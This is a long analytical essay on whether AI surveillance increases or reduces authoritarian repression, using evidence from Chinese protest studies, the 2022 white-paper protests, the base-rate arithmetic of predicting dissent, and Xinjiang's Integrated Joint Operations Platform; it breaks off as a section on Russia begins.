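The main pattern is the same in this study and in Beraja and colleagues. Cameras matter little without software, and software matters most where there are many cameras. Their agreement makes the pattern more credible because they count protests and cameras differently. Both measure facial recognition from purchase records, though, so an error in those records could affect both.

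### Problems with the comparisons

The news-based count misses most protests. In *CASM*, Zhang and Pan (2019) trained software to recognise reports of protests in the text and pictures of Chinese social media posts, and found more than 100,000 events between 2010 and 2017. As with lists of political prisoners, the gaps matter most if surveillance changes what gets reported. Suppose two cities each have 100 protests and journalists normally report ten in each. If police in one city use facial recognition to find and silence the people who film protests, journalists there may report only seven. The technology would then seem to have reduced protest by 30 percent when it had only reduced reporting.

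Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that their counts are close to those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. They also argue that censorship should affect protests, demands and threats differently, yet all three show a similar pattern. This second argument is weaker than it seems. The three estimates point in the same direction, but only the one for protests is significant at the 5 percent level, and the one for demands is close to zero.

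Beraja and colleagues identify facial recognition contracts in the purchase records by supplier. Some suppliers, such as Hikvision, also make hardware, so some of these contracts may be for ordinary equipment. Such errors usually make a real effect look smaller, unless the police forces that buy the most equipment of any kind are also unusual in other ways.

That possibility is the most serious objection to both studies, because nobody assigned the software to cities at random. Beraja and colleagues allow rich or populous prefectures to have more or less unrest in any given quarter, but not to have unrest that responds differently to the weather. If large cities buy the most software and also have riot police who can reach a crowd quickly, the police may be preventing thunder and distant protests from leading to local ones.

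The paper tests some explanations of this kind. Neither past unrest nor its leader's promotion prospects change how a prefecture responds to the weather, and adjusting for earlier police recruitment leaves the estimate almost unchanged. These checks rule out some obvious alternatives, but recruitment is a poor measure of how many officers a city can send to a protest or how many residents its officials visit at home.

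The same objection applies to the street-view study's city-level result. A city that buys facial recognition may also hire more neighbourhood agents, and Guo found that agents, unlike cameras, stop complaints from growing into unrest.

### Fewer recruits, more desk jobs

A facial recognition match can stop a protest only if someone acts on it. According to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), Han Zhang argues that authoritarian governments depend on local police and neighbourhood workers to do this, and have rarely been able to check whether those people patrol and report.

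Buying more facial recognition software seems to lead police to hire fewer people and put a larger share of new recruits into desk jobs rather than patrols. An increase of one standard deviation in a prefecture's contracts is associated with about six fewer recruits the following year, or a tenth of the average, though this estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. The share of desk jobs rises by between four and five percentage points. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the software does some of the work of patrol officers, but that police still need people to analyse its output.

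This is some of the best direct evidence that machines replace police labour, but hiring fewer recruits may only slow the growth of a police force. The figures also leave out neighbourhood agents, whose work may increase when software identifies more people to visit.

The decline in hiring is also compatible with Xu's finding that surveillance increased political arrests, because officers who once patrolled a square can now pursue people the software has identified.

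### Fewer protests could mean more or fewer arrests

Suppose police in a city detain five people at each of 100 protests a year, or 500 in total. They then acquire facial recognition, and protests fall to 75 a year. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| Why there are fewer protests | Detained at protests | Detained before or afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stay at home because they fear identification | 375 | 0 | 375 |
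| Police detain ten organisers before each of the 25 missing protests | 375 | 250 | 625 |
| People stay at home, and police trace three more people after each remaining protest | 375 | 225 | 600 |

The number of protests is the same in every row, but total detentions fall by a quarter in one case and rise by a fifth or more in the others. If police prevent protests by detaining people, total detentions rise whenever police detain more than five people per protest prevented. Police might also prevent a protest with a warning or a promise to fix the problem, neither of which would appear in detention figures.

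Researchers interpret the decline differently. Martin Beraja says in an interview for *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (Dizikes, 2023) that the results suggest "the technology is effective in chilling unrest", which sounds like deterrence. The article mentions both deterrence and tracking suspicious people in their daily lives, but its evidence on how police use the technology is anecdotal. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* argues that facial recognition mainly helps police find organisers before a protest grows.

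The weak effect of cameras alone somewhat supports the view that police are acting early. People on the street can see a camera but usually can't tell whether it has facial recognition. If fear of being watched were enough to deter protest, cameras should reduce it with or without the software.

But people can fear the software without inspecting a camera. Chinese media often publicise cases in which surveillance helps police catch a suspect. ChinaFile cites a 2019 online survey in which 57 percent of respondents worried that facial recognition could reveal their whereabouts. The respondents chose to take part, so they may have worried more than most people, but many Chinese residents clearly knew about the technology. Someone who hears that police identified a friend after a protest may also stay away from the next one.

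Xu's results make it more plausible that at least part of the decline came from preventive arrests, but they mostly concern cameras without facial recognition. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many people the police detained before, during and after protests, in cities with and without the software.

### The protests of November 2022

In late November 2022, a fire killed at least ten people in a locked-down apartment building in Urumqi, in western China. Residents of nearly every major city held vigils, according to NPR (2023), and many raised blank sheets of white paper. Human Rights Watch's *China free white paper protesters* (2023) estimates that thousands of people protested against the government's strict COVID-19 measures, and some denounced the Communist Party.

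China's surveillance system did not prevent these protests, even though police had been buying facial recognition for years. This fits the idea that such systems work better against organisers police can find in advance than against a sudden national reaction to a tragedy. But this is only one case, and nobody knows how many more people would have protested without the cameras.

The technology seems to have mattered more after the protests. Police called one man two days after he joined a protest in Beijing, according to Deccan Herald's *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters*. The officer said facial recognition had identified him, and spent ten minutes trying to intimidate him. The man had not worn a hat or sunglasses, and had taken off his medical mask at one point.

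Police may have exaggerated what the software could do. As Kalyvas argues about armies, a reputation for accurate targeting can deter people even if the targeting is poor. But documents show that police had suitable equipment. Biometric Update's *Surveillance states* (2023) summarises a Washington Post investigation of police purchases, which found that cameras around one of the Beijing protest sites used facial recognition and were supposed to work on people wearing masks. A district of Shanghai bought a similar system with 620 cameras, covering a street where people had protested a month earlier. Beraja and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier years, with purchases soon after unrest.

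Police also had other ways to find protesters. Wang Shengsheng, a lawyer who received more than 20 calls from protesters or from friends and relatives of detainees, told AFP (2022) that Beijing police may have used phone location data or the health codes that people scanned in taxis. Wang thought police in some other cities relied on camera footage and facial recognition. Many of the callers from Beijing said they had only walked past the protests.

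Facial recognition can confirm who was on a street but not why they were there. Suppose 1,000 people protest while 4,000 others pass through the area. If a system names all 5,000 correctly and police treat everyone on the list as a protester, they will be right about only 20 percent of them. Police need other evidence, such as messages or interrogations, to separate the two groups. Using such a list can make repression less selective than arresting people on the spot, because the list includes people who were only passing by.

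Most of the detentions Wang heard about lasted less than 24 hours, according to AFP. Lists of political prisoners would probably miss them, but a short detention can lead to disappearance or arrest. Beijing police held the book editor Cao Zhixin and five friends for 24 hours on 30 November, after they had attended a riverside vigil. *Anti zero COVID white paper protesters face forced disappearance in China* (Global Voices, 2023) reports that the friends began to disappear from 18 December. Cao was arrested later, and the wider crackdown attracted public attention only in mid-January, when a video Cao had recorded in advance was released. NPR had confirmed only eight arrests by 11 January. A researcher who counted detentions during the week of the protests would have missed the later ones.

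The government also gave the protesters much of what they wanted by ending its zero-COVID policy in December, while secretly detaining some of them. Protests might have stopped after that concession even if police had identified nobody.

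## How accurately software can predict who will dissent

Chinese police could not tell from footage alone which people near the vigils of November 2022 had come to protest. Predicting who will organise the next protest is harder, because that person may not have done anything yet. If software can't make that prediction, better surveillance helps the police punish known critics but doesn't help them work out which of the critics' quiet neighbours they can safely leave alone.

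### Identifying a person and predicting what they will do

Software can identify people on an existing list very accurately. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and had ten false alerts, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from the same deployments. If each arrest followed a correct alert, about 99 percent of alerts were correct.

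In a trial at London railway stations, the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got a single alert, which was false, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Both forces had about one false alert per 300,000 faces, but precision was zero at the stations, compared with 99 percent for the other force. One alert is too few to judge the software, but precision probably differed because hardly anyone on the watchlist walked past the station cameras.

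Police can also correct a mistaken identity quickly by checking an identity card, but no document can prove that someone won't organise a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore expect AI to work well when the police already have a suspect, and much less well when it has to pick risky people out of millions nobody had reason to suspect.

Language models can identify some people who write under false names. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their real profiles, removed the identifying details and asked an AI agent to work out who they were. It named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 each. These users had been open about their identity, so people who try to hide theirs are probably harder to identify. But a government that wants to punish an anonymous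 critic for something already written only has to identify the critic, not predict who will dissent.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a province has 10,000,000 residents, of whom 1,000 will organise a protest next year, and software flags 90 percent of these organisers in advance. If it also flags 1 percent of everyone else, its list contains 900 organisers and 99,990 other people, so only 0.9 percent of the people on it are organisers. If it instead flagged 0.01 percent of everyone else, the list would contain 900 organisers and about 1,000 other people, so 47 percent would be organisers.

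In general, if s is the share of organisers that the software flags, f the false-alarm rate, and b the base rate (the share of the population who are organisers), then

precision = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

In this example, 0.01 percent of residents are organisers. For at least half of the people on the list to be organisers, the software can wrongly flag no more than about 0.009 percent of the other residents. A claim that software is "99 percent accurate" therefore means very little, since software that flagged nobody would be correct for 99.99 percent of residents.

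More processing power might lower the false-alarm rate, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they argue that no amount of it can change this arithmetic. At London's rate of one in 300,000, the software would wrongly flag about 33 people in the whole province, and its precision would be 96 percent. Its actual precision depends on how close it can get to that rate when it has to predict conduct instead of matching faces.

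Even the list with 0.9 percent precision is somewhat useful to the police, because a person on it is about 90 times as likely to be an organiser as the average resident. They could use it as a first filter and have officers review each name. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect such reviews to become a bottleneck, but at an hour per person, 50 officers could finish the list in about a year. A bigger problem is that an officer reading the same file may be no better than the software at predicting who will act.

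### What moving the threshold trades away

Prediction software usually gives each person a risk score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be before the police act. The first three rows of this table show the same hypothetical software at different thresholds.

| | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 900 | 100 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
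| Middle threshold | 700 | 300 | 9,999 | 6.5% |
| High threshold | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 31% |
| Better software | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 47% |

Raising the threshold from low to high spares about 99,000 people who are not organisers, but it also makes the police miss 450 more organisers. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma. The police can spare those people without missing more organisers only if the software improves.

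The dilemma is less severe for a government that doesn't need to catch everyone. In the example city, detaining half the organisers was enough to end the movement, so its government could set a fairly high threshold. A government that believes a single missed organiser could bring it down will set a low one.

### Why data on dissent are poor

Developers can train facial recognition on millions of photos, but a province with 1,000 organisers a year provides very few examples for training software to predict dissent. These organisers may also have little in common. A farmer who has lost land and a student who attends a vigil probably differ in age, friends and reading habits.

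The examples also come from police records, which list only the people the police caught. Suppose two districts each have 50 organisers, but police watch the first more closely and catch 30 there and 10 in the second. Software trained on these arrests will treat residents of the first district as three times as dangerous. If the police then send more officers there, they will make more arrests, which will seem to confirm the prediction.

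Preventive arrests make the records less useful for judging the software's accuracy. When police detain someone before a protest, nobody finds out whether that person would have organised one. A harmless person and a real organiser leave the same record, in which the software raised an alert, the police made an arrest and no protest followed. A government could therefore run a very inaccurate system for years and believe it was working.

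People also change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for. They leave their phones at home or, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes, invent puns and euphemisms to get past censors. People who say nothing provide no examples for training the software.

The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" and tested it on censorship software, in an experiment that Farrell (2023) describes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. Yang used a model from a Chinese social media company to score the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Training on more posts of the same kind barely improved accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users were free of Chinese censorship, improved it significantly. Yang reports in the abstract of a 2025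 conference paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, that accuracy falls as repression increases, especially during political crises.

Margaret Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, says in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that the software has few examples of what people might say in a crisis, because they normally avoid sensitive subjects. When a crisis leads them to speak openly, the software fails to recognise much of what they write. The blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in 2022 were an extreme case, since they contained no words for a filter to detect.

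Yang and Roberts (2023) point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that free speech in democracies can provide data that improve the software dictatorships use for repression. Such data are limited, though. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, according to Yang (2024) in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, and people abroad don't discuss quite the same things as people at home would if they could speak freely.

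Yang's experiment is good evidence that repression damages the data that censors rely on. But it tests whether software can recognise a sensitive post, which is probably easier than predicting who will organise a protest, because the software can analyse the post itself.

### Does AI mislead autocrats?

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022) argues that AI can make rulers' mistakes worse. Officials whose careers depend on good numbers have a reason to falsify them. *Juking the Stats* describes this problem in economic statistics, which governments use as a cheap way to monitor their subordinates. Software trained on false numbers produces false results, and a ruler may trust those results more because they come from a machine. Democracies have similar problems with biased software, but journalists and opposition parties can expose them.

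Farrell later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims", and the case for them is still mostly theoretical. One incident shows how officials can corrupt such a system. In 2022, people in Henan province who could not withdraw their savings from rural banks planned to travel and protest. Local officials already knew who the depositors were, so they did not need to predict who would dissent. They reportedly turned the depositors' COVID-19 health codes red, which barred them from travelling. Anyone in Beijing who relied on the codes would have mistaken the banking scandal for an outbreak of disease.

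Rulers can also mislead themselves without AI. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a dictator who has more to lose after each round of repression, and so appoints loyal advisers over competent ones and makes worse decisions. AI might help such a ruler. Roberts notes that it could let governments rely less on people whose interests differ from their own. A county official can falsify a monthly report more easily than a camera feed that goes straight to the capital. AI is probably more likely to mislead a ruler when more of its data passes through officials with something to hide.

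Companies that sell the software also have reasons to exaggerate. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that firms at a police equipment exhibition in Beijing in June 2026 advertised cameras that they said could measure suspects' vital signs and "core motivation". *AI-empowered safety* (2026), from Chinese state media, credits AI, including predictive crime prevention, with helping to cut criminal cases by 12.8 percent in 2025. But a fall in crime doesn't show how many of the people the software flagged were harmless.

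Mei (2026) finds in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* that the Communist Party increasingly relies on AI to manage threats to its rule, and warns that this may create new vulnerabilities. These would not necessarily reduce repression. A ruler who sees threats that do not exist will detain harmless people. One who misses real threats may detain fewer people for a while, then send troops against an unexpected protest.

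### Can newer models detect what people do not say?

People who never mention politics may still reveal their views. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave language models posts by Americans on subjects such as religion, music and cars, and asked whether each writer leaned Republican or Democratic. They measured success with the F1 score, which here would be 0.5 for random guesses and 1 for perfect ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.685 for users of a debating site and 0.799 for Reddit users. Its confidence was higher for texts with culturally loaded terms such as "Tesla" or "Taylor Swift".

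GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better. The researchers also did not have to train it on other users' posts. This partly answers Yang's objection, because a model that was already trained on a large part of the world's internet depends less on what people dare to write on Weibo.

On the other hand, everyone in the study had stated a party preference or been active in a partisan forum, so they may have been easier to classify than most people. American party loyalties also show up in tastes and vocabulary in ways that opposition to the Chinese government may not.

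The samples were also split almost evenly between the parties, so the base rate was not low. An F1 score of 0.8 in such a sample means the model classifies roughly 80 percent of people correctly. If software could distinguish future organisers from other residents equally well, it would flag 800 of the province's 1,000 organisers and almost 2,000,000 other people, giving a precision of 0.04 percent.

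The same software would be much better at finding people who merely dislike the government. If 30 percent of residents were hostile, it would flag 3.8 million people, and 63 percent of them would be hostile. Newer models may therefore give governments a better idea of who is discontented long before the models can predict who will act. A government could use that information either to direct welfare at discontented groups or to widen its definition of a threat.

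More data also can't reveal a decision that nobody has made yet, such as the decision to protest after the fire in Urumqi.

*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites figures indicating that dissent in China has continued to rise despite the growth of surveillance. This is only weak evidence that prediction works poorly, because police may foresee many protests over unpaid wages and choose to tolerate them, and nobody knows how many other protests they have prevented.

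### When officials are punished only for missing a threat

The official who sets the threshold may care more about a career than about accuracy. Suppose a missed organiser costs the official M and a wrongful detention costs W. If p is the probability that a particular person is an organiser, the official gains from detaining that person when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, which means when

p > W / (W + M)

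If missing one organiser is as bad for the official as ten wrongful detentions, the official will detain anyone with more than a 9 percent chance of being an organiser. If missing one is as bad as 1,000 wrongful detentions, the cut-off falls to 0.1 percent. If wrongful detentions don't matter to the official, it makes sense to detain everyone who poses any risk, as long as there is cell space.

In the threshold table, if police detain everyone on the list, moving from the high threshold to the low one raises detentions from about 1,450 to 100,890, or about 220 extra detentions for each extra organiser caught. Poor precision does not stop an official with this policy from using the software, and it greatly increases how many people are detained.

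Chinese officials seem to have incentives of this kind. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford University, tells Truex that they accept many false positives, and even mass internment, to avoid any false negatives. The neighbourhood agents in Guo's study have a similar reason to be overcautious, because they lose pay when a complaint grows into collective action. More accurate software might not change this much, because an official who fears only missed threats could use it to look for the last 100 organisers instead of sparing the 99,990 people who are not organisers.

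Public anger might force the government to raise the threshold. Anastasopoulos and Lian predict "threshold whiplash", in which local officials target too many people, the public protests and Beijing abruptly loosens control. Their main example is the end of the zero-COVID policy. But that policy restricted the whole population to control a disease, so its end is weak evidence of how people would react to the detention of suspected dissidents.

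Pan argues that the lockdowns provoked protests because they disrupted daily life for a large share of the population. Pan doubts, with good reason, that there will be a similar backlash if only a few people suffer from false alarms while most notice less street crime. Even the low threshold in the example affects only about 1 percent of residents. Roberts adds that more accurate software could reduce the backlash further and so strengthen the surveillance system.

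The police may be a more immediate limit. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that the people who carry out a ruler's coercion can shirk or disobey. Officers with 100,000 names to pursue may quietly ignore most of them. But they have less reason to do so if their superiors set arrest targets, and the public has less reason to object if most detainees belong to a minority, as in Xinjiang.

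## Xinjiang: risk lists and mass detention

In Xinjiang, a region of about 26 million people in north-west China, the government combined detailed surveillance with mass detention. About 45 percent of residents are Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to a million of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, or up to one in 13, in "political education" camps. The rate was higher in some places. The Xinjiang Police Files, internal records that became public in 2022, indicate that more than 12 percent of adults in Konasheher county were in a camp or prison in 2017 and 2018.

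Authorities in Xinjiang detained people on a mass scale even though they collected more data about individuals than authorities almost anywhere else in China. This suggests that better information does not reliably lead governments to detain fewer people. It is less clear how much the software contributed, because the decision to detain so many people was political.

### How the platform collects information

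Officials in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combines data about residents and sends out the names of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of its phone app and hired a German security company to reverse-engineer it. The researchers could see what officials had to ask and report, but they could not log in or examine the central system, so they could not see everything the software did with the answers.

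Some of the platform's data come from cameras and checkpoints. Equipment at some checkpoints reads identity cards, recognises faces and secretly records the identifying numbers of people's phones. Drivers have to swipe their identity cards to buy petrol, so the platform can check whether the buyer owns the car. It also receives information about electricity use and parcel deliveries.

Officials collect much of the rest of the data by hand. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 government employees to visit residents regularly and enter details such as their height, blood type and relatives into apps. Automation has therefore created a great deal of work for officials in Xinjiang, whatever its effect on police recruitment elsewhere in China.

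The platform uses facial recognition, but Human Rights Watch found that much of it seems to follow simple rules. For example, if someone other than the registered owner is driving a car, the system prompts an officer to find out why. The central software may be more advanced, but the available evidence from Xinjiang shows more about what a government can do with a lot of data and crude rules than about what it can do with sophisticated prediction.

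### From a suspicious act to a camp

The app marks 36 types of people for special attention. They include unofficial imams and people who went on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, as well as people who stopped using a smartphone, rarely use their front door or collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". The app also treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and Skype. Even being related to someone with a new phone number can lead to an investigation.

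If a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, the platform sends an officer the meter reading. The officer visits and picks an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation or farming. Another option marks the resident as suspicious for having no explanation. The officer then decides whether the police should investigate further. When the system recognises someone at a checkpoint, it can instead send officers an instruction to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

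Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) shows how such flags could end in detention. It analyses a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture whom the platform flagged and officials sent to camps between 2016 and 2018. Officials detained one woman for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. They detained another woman for visiting the city of Kashgar and spending a night in Hotan, once each in 2013, and a man partly for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s.

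About 10 percent of the entries give terrorism or extremism as the reason, but none of these includes an allegation that the person committed, supported or planned violence. Roughly four in five people in this group were listed because a relative had shared forbidden material or been detained for terrorism or extremism.

The spreadsheet is probably authentic. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it, and a foreign phone number on it still reached the sister. But it covers only part of one prefecture and lists only people the platform had flagged, so it can't show how many detainees elsewhere were sent to camps without the use of software.

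This repression is hard to classify. Each person on the list has an individual reason for detention, which makes it look selective, but some of the reasons, such as being "born after the 1980s", apply to an entire generation. Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the list is Uyghur, although Uyghurs make up only about 80 percent of the area's population. If officials had applied the rules equally, a list of 2,000 people would include around 400 from other groups. Some rules concern Islam and would affect Uyghurs more, but many concern phones, travel and identity cards. Officials seem to have used individual data to choose among members of a group they already distrusted.

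The rules also gave people little chance to stay safe by obeying. A former resident told Human Rights Watch that people didn't know which apps or websites the police considered unlawful, and nobody could undo a trip from years earlier. Kalyvas would expect such punishment to be a poor deterrent, at least where its victims can join an armed rival of the government. Uyghurs in Xinjiang had no such rival nearby, so this weakness probably did the government little harm.

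### One week in June 2017

The China Cables, classified documents that journalists published in 2019, include bulletins about the platform's results. The most useful, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. That week the platform sent local officials the names of 24,412 people flagged as suspicious.

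| What happened to them | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not be detained for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

The last row is the difference between the total and the four reported outcomes. If nobody appears under two outcomes, officers cleared at most 419 people, or fewer than one in 50. The officers' checks, which should protect people from a crude rule, protected hardly anyone. Many of those still free seem to have avoided detention for practical reasons. The bulletin reports problems with people who had moved away, were using someone else's documents or were dead.

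Officials also treated flagged people unequally. The bulletin describes public employees and university students as difficult to handle. Public employees cleared under the rules could write a guarantee, while officials were to give students "criticism and education".

This week probably included a backlog, because the regional leadership had only just ordered the platform to send more names to the prefectures. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the week's figure by 52, which would give more than 800,000 people sent to camps in a year.

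The Command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), dated four days later, describes how officials made one of these lists. They started with 1,869,310 Uyghurs who had used a Chinese file-sharing app called Kuai Ya, or Zapya, since July 2016. They then searched for users with other "harmful" labels and got 40,557 names. The list had 3,925 entries for unauthorised imams, 5,576 for the imams' associates and only 32 for people who had joined terrorist organisations. Local officials had to investigate everyone and report back within three days. If they could not rule out suspicion, they were to send the person for "concentrated training".

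That instruction matters more than the accuracy of the list. Officials can rarely prove in three days that somebody is harmless, and under this rule people were detained when officials were unsure. This is an extreme case of officials having much more to fear from missing a threat than from detaining someone wrongly.

### China's account

The Chinese government describes its policy as a response to terrorism. Xinjiang had serious violence, including riots in 2009 and the bombing of a market in its capital, Urumqi, in 2014. Some Uyghurs also joined armed groups in Syria and Afghanistan. According to a government paper cited in the UN human rights office's assessment of the region (OHCHR 2022), the authorities had arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices since 2014. The government also says Xinjiang has had no terrorist incident since 2016. It calls the camps vocational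 training centres and says they educate people who have committed minor offences instead of punishing them harshly.

China rejected OHCHR's findings as the product of "disinformation and lies", according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*. OHCHR interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in Xinjiang's facilities. It judged some of the leaked documents highly likely to be authentic, could not verify others, and did not base any finding on a leaked document alone.

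The government's own figures make its account hard to accept. Four prefectures sent 15,683 people for "education and training" in one week, more than all the terrorists the government claims to have arrested in about five years. Minor offences could explain the difference only if receiving a phone call from a sister counts as an offence. The absence of attacks since 2016 is relevant, but it doesn't show that mass detention was necessary, because the authorities were also adding police stations, checkpoints and border controls at the time, and they tightly restrict information about violence.

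### Did the software cause mass detention?

The evidence mostly suggests that the software made the scale of detention possible rather than causing it, though in some cases it clearly just recorded decisions that officials would have made anyway.

The political criteria are older than the platform. According to OHCHR, local authorities reportedly began distributing a list of 75 signs of religious extremism in December 2014. The signs included young and middle-aged men having big beards and people suddenly giving up drinking and smoking. An official could have used a paper copy of that list to detain thousands of people before the platform existed.

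Arrest quotas also contributed. An official who helped to run the system told Human Rights Watch that arrests initially targeted people accused of spreading terrorist videos, funding militants or rioting. After the authorities set quotas, the official said, officers began arresting people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, and accusing them of extremism. In such cases, a database record may have served mainly to justify the arrest.

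In the June 2017 figures, officials in Hotan sent about 75 percent of the people the platform flagged there to "education and training", while officials in Kizilsu sent about 28 percent. The translated prefecture figures contain errors, but these are much too small to explain the gap. Differences in who was flagged may explain part of it, but local decisions also seem to have affected detention a great deal, even though the names came from the same software.

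The official said that officers later marked few people as suspicious. When the system lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had just been working in the fields and enter his "yes" in the app. They had too many cases to check properly, and many were tired or felt guilty. This supports Lian's point that rulers depend on people who can shirk. But overwork did not protect people in June 2017, when officers were under pressure from above to detain them.

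But the software also let officials search for conduct that no neighbour could have reported. Nobody could have compiled a list of 1.87 million app users by asking around. The Command's *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) identifies 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account with the same identity card at least three times, and its *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) identifies 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. The bulletins' numbering suggests that the Command issued 18 more in the 13 days after No. 2. Each search gave local officials new people to investigate, so easier access to information widened the set of targets, as the theories of complementarity predict.

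If the government had already decided to detain people on a huge scale, surveillance may have spared some of them. The search of app users excluded 98 percent of them, and without such precise data the government might have detained even more people, since it plainly distrusted Uyghurs as a group. But surveillance did not stop the government from deciding to detain on that scale. Without the data, officials also would not have known who used the app, and using it would have been no reason to suspect anyone.

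Governments have carried out mass arrests without computers, as Taiwan's rulers did in 1949 and 1950. A surveillance platform like Xinjiang's also may not be enough by itself to lead to mass detention. A procurement document from January 2020 indicates that the company behind the Xinjiang system built a similar one in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims. Human Rights Watch reports the closure of mosques and Arabic-language schools in Ningxia, but no comparable mass detention. This is only weak evidence, because it is unclear how officials there use the system.

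### Why the policy changed

In *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression* (2020), Sheena Chestnut Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici offer an explanation for the timing of the mass detention. They argue that Chinese leaders became more worried between 2014 and 2016 about contact between Uyghurs and militant groups in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. The leaders also came to believe that China's Muslims were more vulnerable to these groups than they had thought. The leaders therefore tried to protect the whole population from "infection", which would explain why they chose collective detention and re-education instead of looking only for militants.

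If this is right, better information about individuals could not have reduced detention much, because a government that considers a whole population susceptible has little reason to leave alone the people it knows have done nothing wrong.

The platform's monitoring of foreign calls, passports and relatives abroad fits this explanation well. Other targets fit less well. Having too many children, for example, has no clear connection with foreign militants, but it is among both the app's 36 types and the reasons for detention in Aksu. *Counterterrorism or Cultural Genocide?* (2020), a reply to Greitens, Lee and Yazici, asks whether the campaign is better understood as the destruction of an indigenous people under the pretext of counterterrorism and job training. It argues that the concept researchers choose affects which information they consider significant.

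The two explanations are partly compatible, since leaders can sincerely fear terrorism and also see a minority's religion and culture as its source. OHCHR finds that Chinese law blurs the distinction between religion and terrorism by treating some personal religious choices as extremism, and extremism as the basis of terrorism. Either motive would lead leaders to define threats very broadly. They could act on either without software, but both motives make a system that can search everybody's records more attractive.

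### What replaced the camps?

China says it has ended the system of training centres, but some of the detention seems to have moved to prisons, so repression has probably fallen less than it would have if the detainees had all gone home. According to Al Jazeera's *Potential 'crimes against humanity' in China's Xinjiang, UN says*, OHCHR found large-scale arbitrary detention between 2017 and 2019, and a parallel increase in the number and length of prison terms.

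Counting detainees can hide the effect of longer sentences. Suppose a county holds 100 people in a camp for a year each, then closes the camp and sends 20 other people to prison for ten years each. The number of people detained falls by 80 percent, but the total time they spend in detention doubles from 100 years to 200. Someone who began a ten-year sentence in 2018 would still be in prison in 2026 unless released early, even if every camp had closed.

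Surveillance may have replaced detention for some of the others. Even while the camps were operating, the platform could confine people to their home district, keep them out of public places or stop them from leaving China. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim could move freely for a week after leaving a police detention centre. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and the police advised him to avoid public places. Another alarm went off at a checkpoint, and he spent the next few weeks at home.

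Release could also lead to supervised work. The woman with the foreign calls was reportedly working in a factory and going home only at weekends, and her sister believes this was against her will. In Turpan, officials used the platform's data to choose politically reliable people for transfer to factories elsewhere in China, often under coercive conditions. Government reports from 2018 and 2019 also describe using the data to vet people for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, so surveillance began to influence who received benefits as well as whom the police detained.

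Better surveillance could make a government more willing to release people, because it can find them again. The Aksu spreadsheet shows that officials let some sick detainees go home but made them return to detention once they recovered. Being able to find people again may have helped the government close camps after 2019, but it would not explain why prison sentences became longer.

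## Russia: facial recognition, preventive detention and wartime repression

Police in Moscow have used surveillance more narrowly than officials in Xinjiang. In 2022 they stopped known government critics in the metro on politically sensitive days and usually released them within hours. Meanwhile, Russian courts have imposed longer sentences in political cases and convicted record numbers of people of treason. Journalists and human rights groups have documented how the police find and stop people, but have not estimated whether facial recognition increased or reduced overall repression.

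### From the metro gate to a police stop

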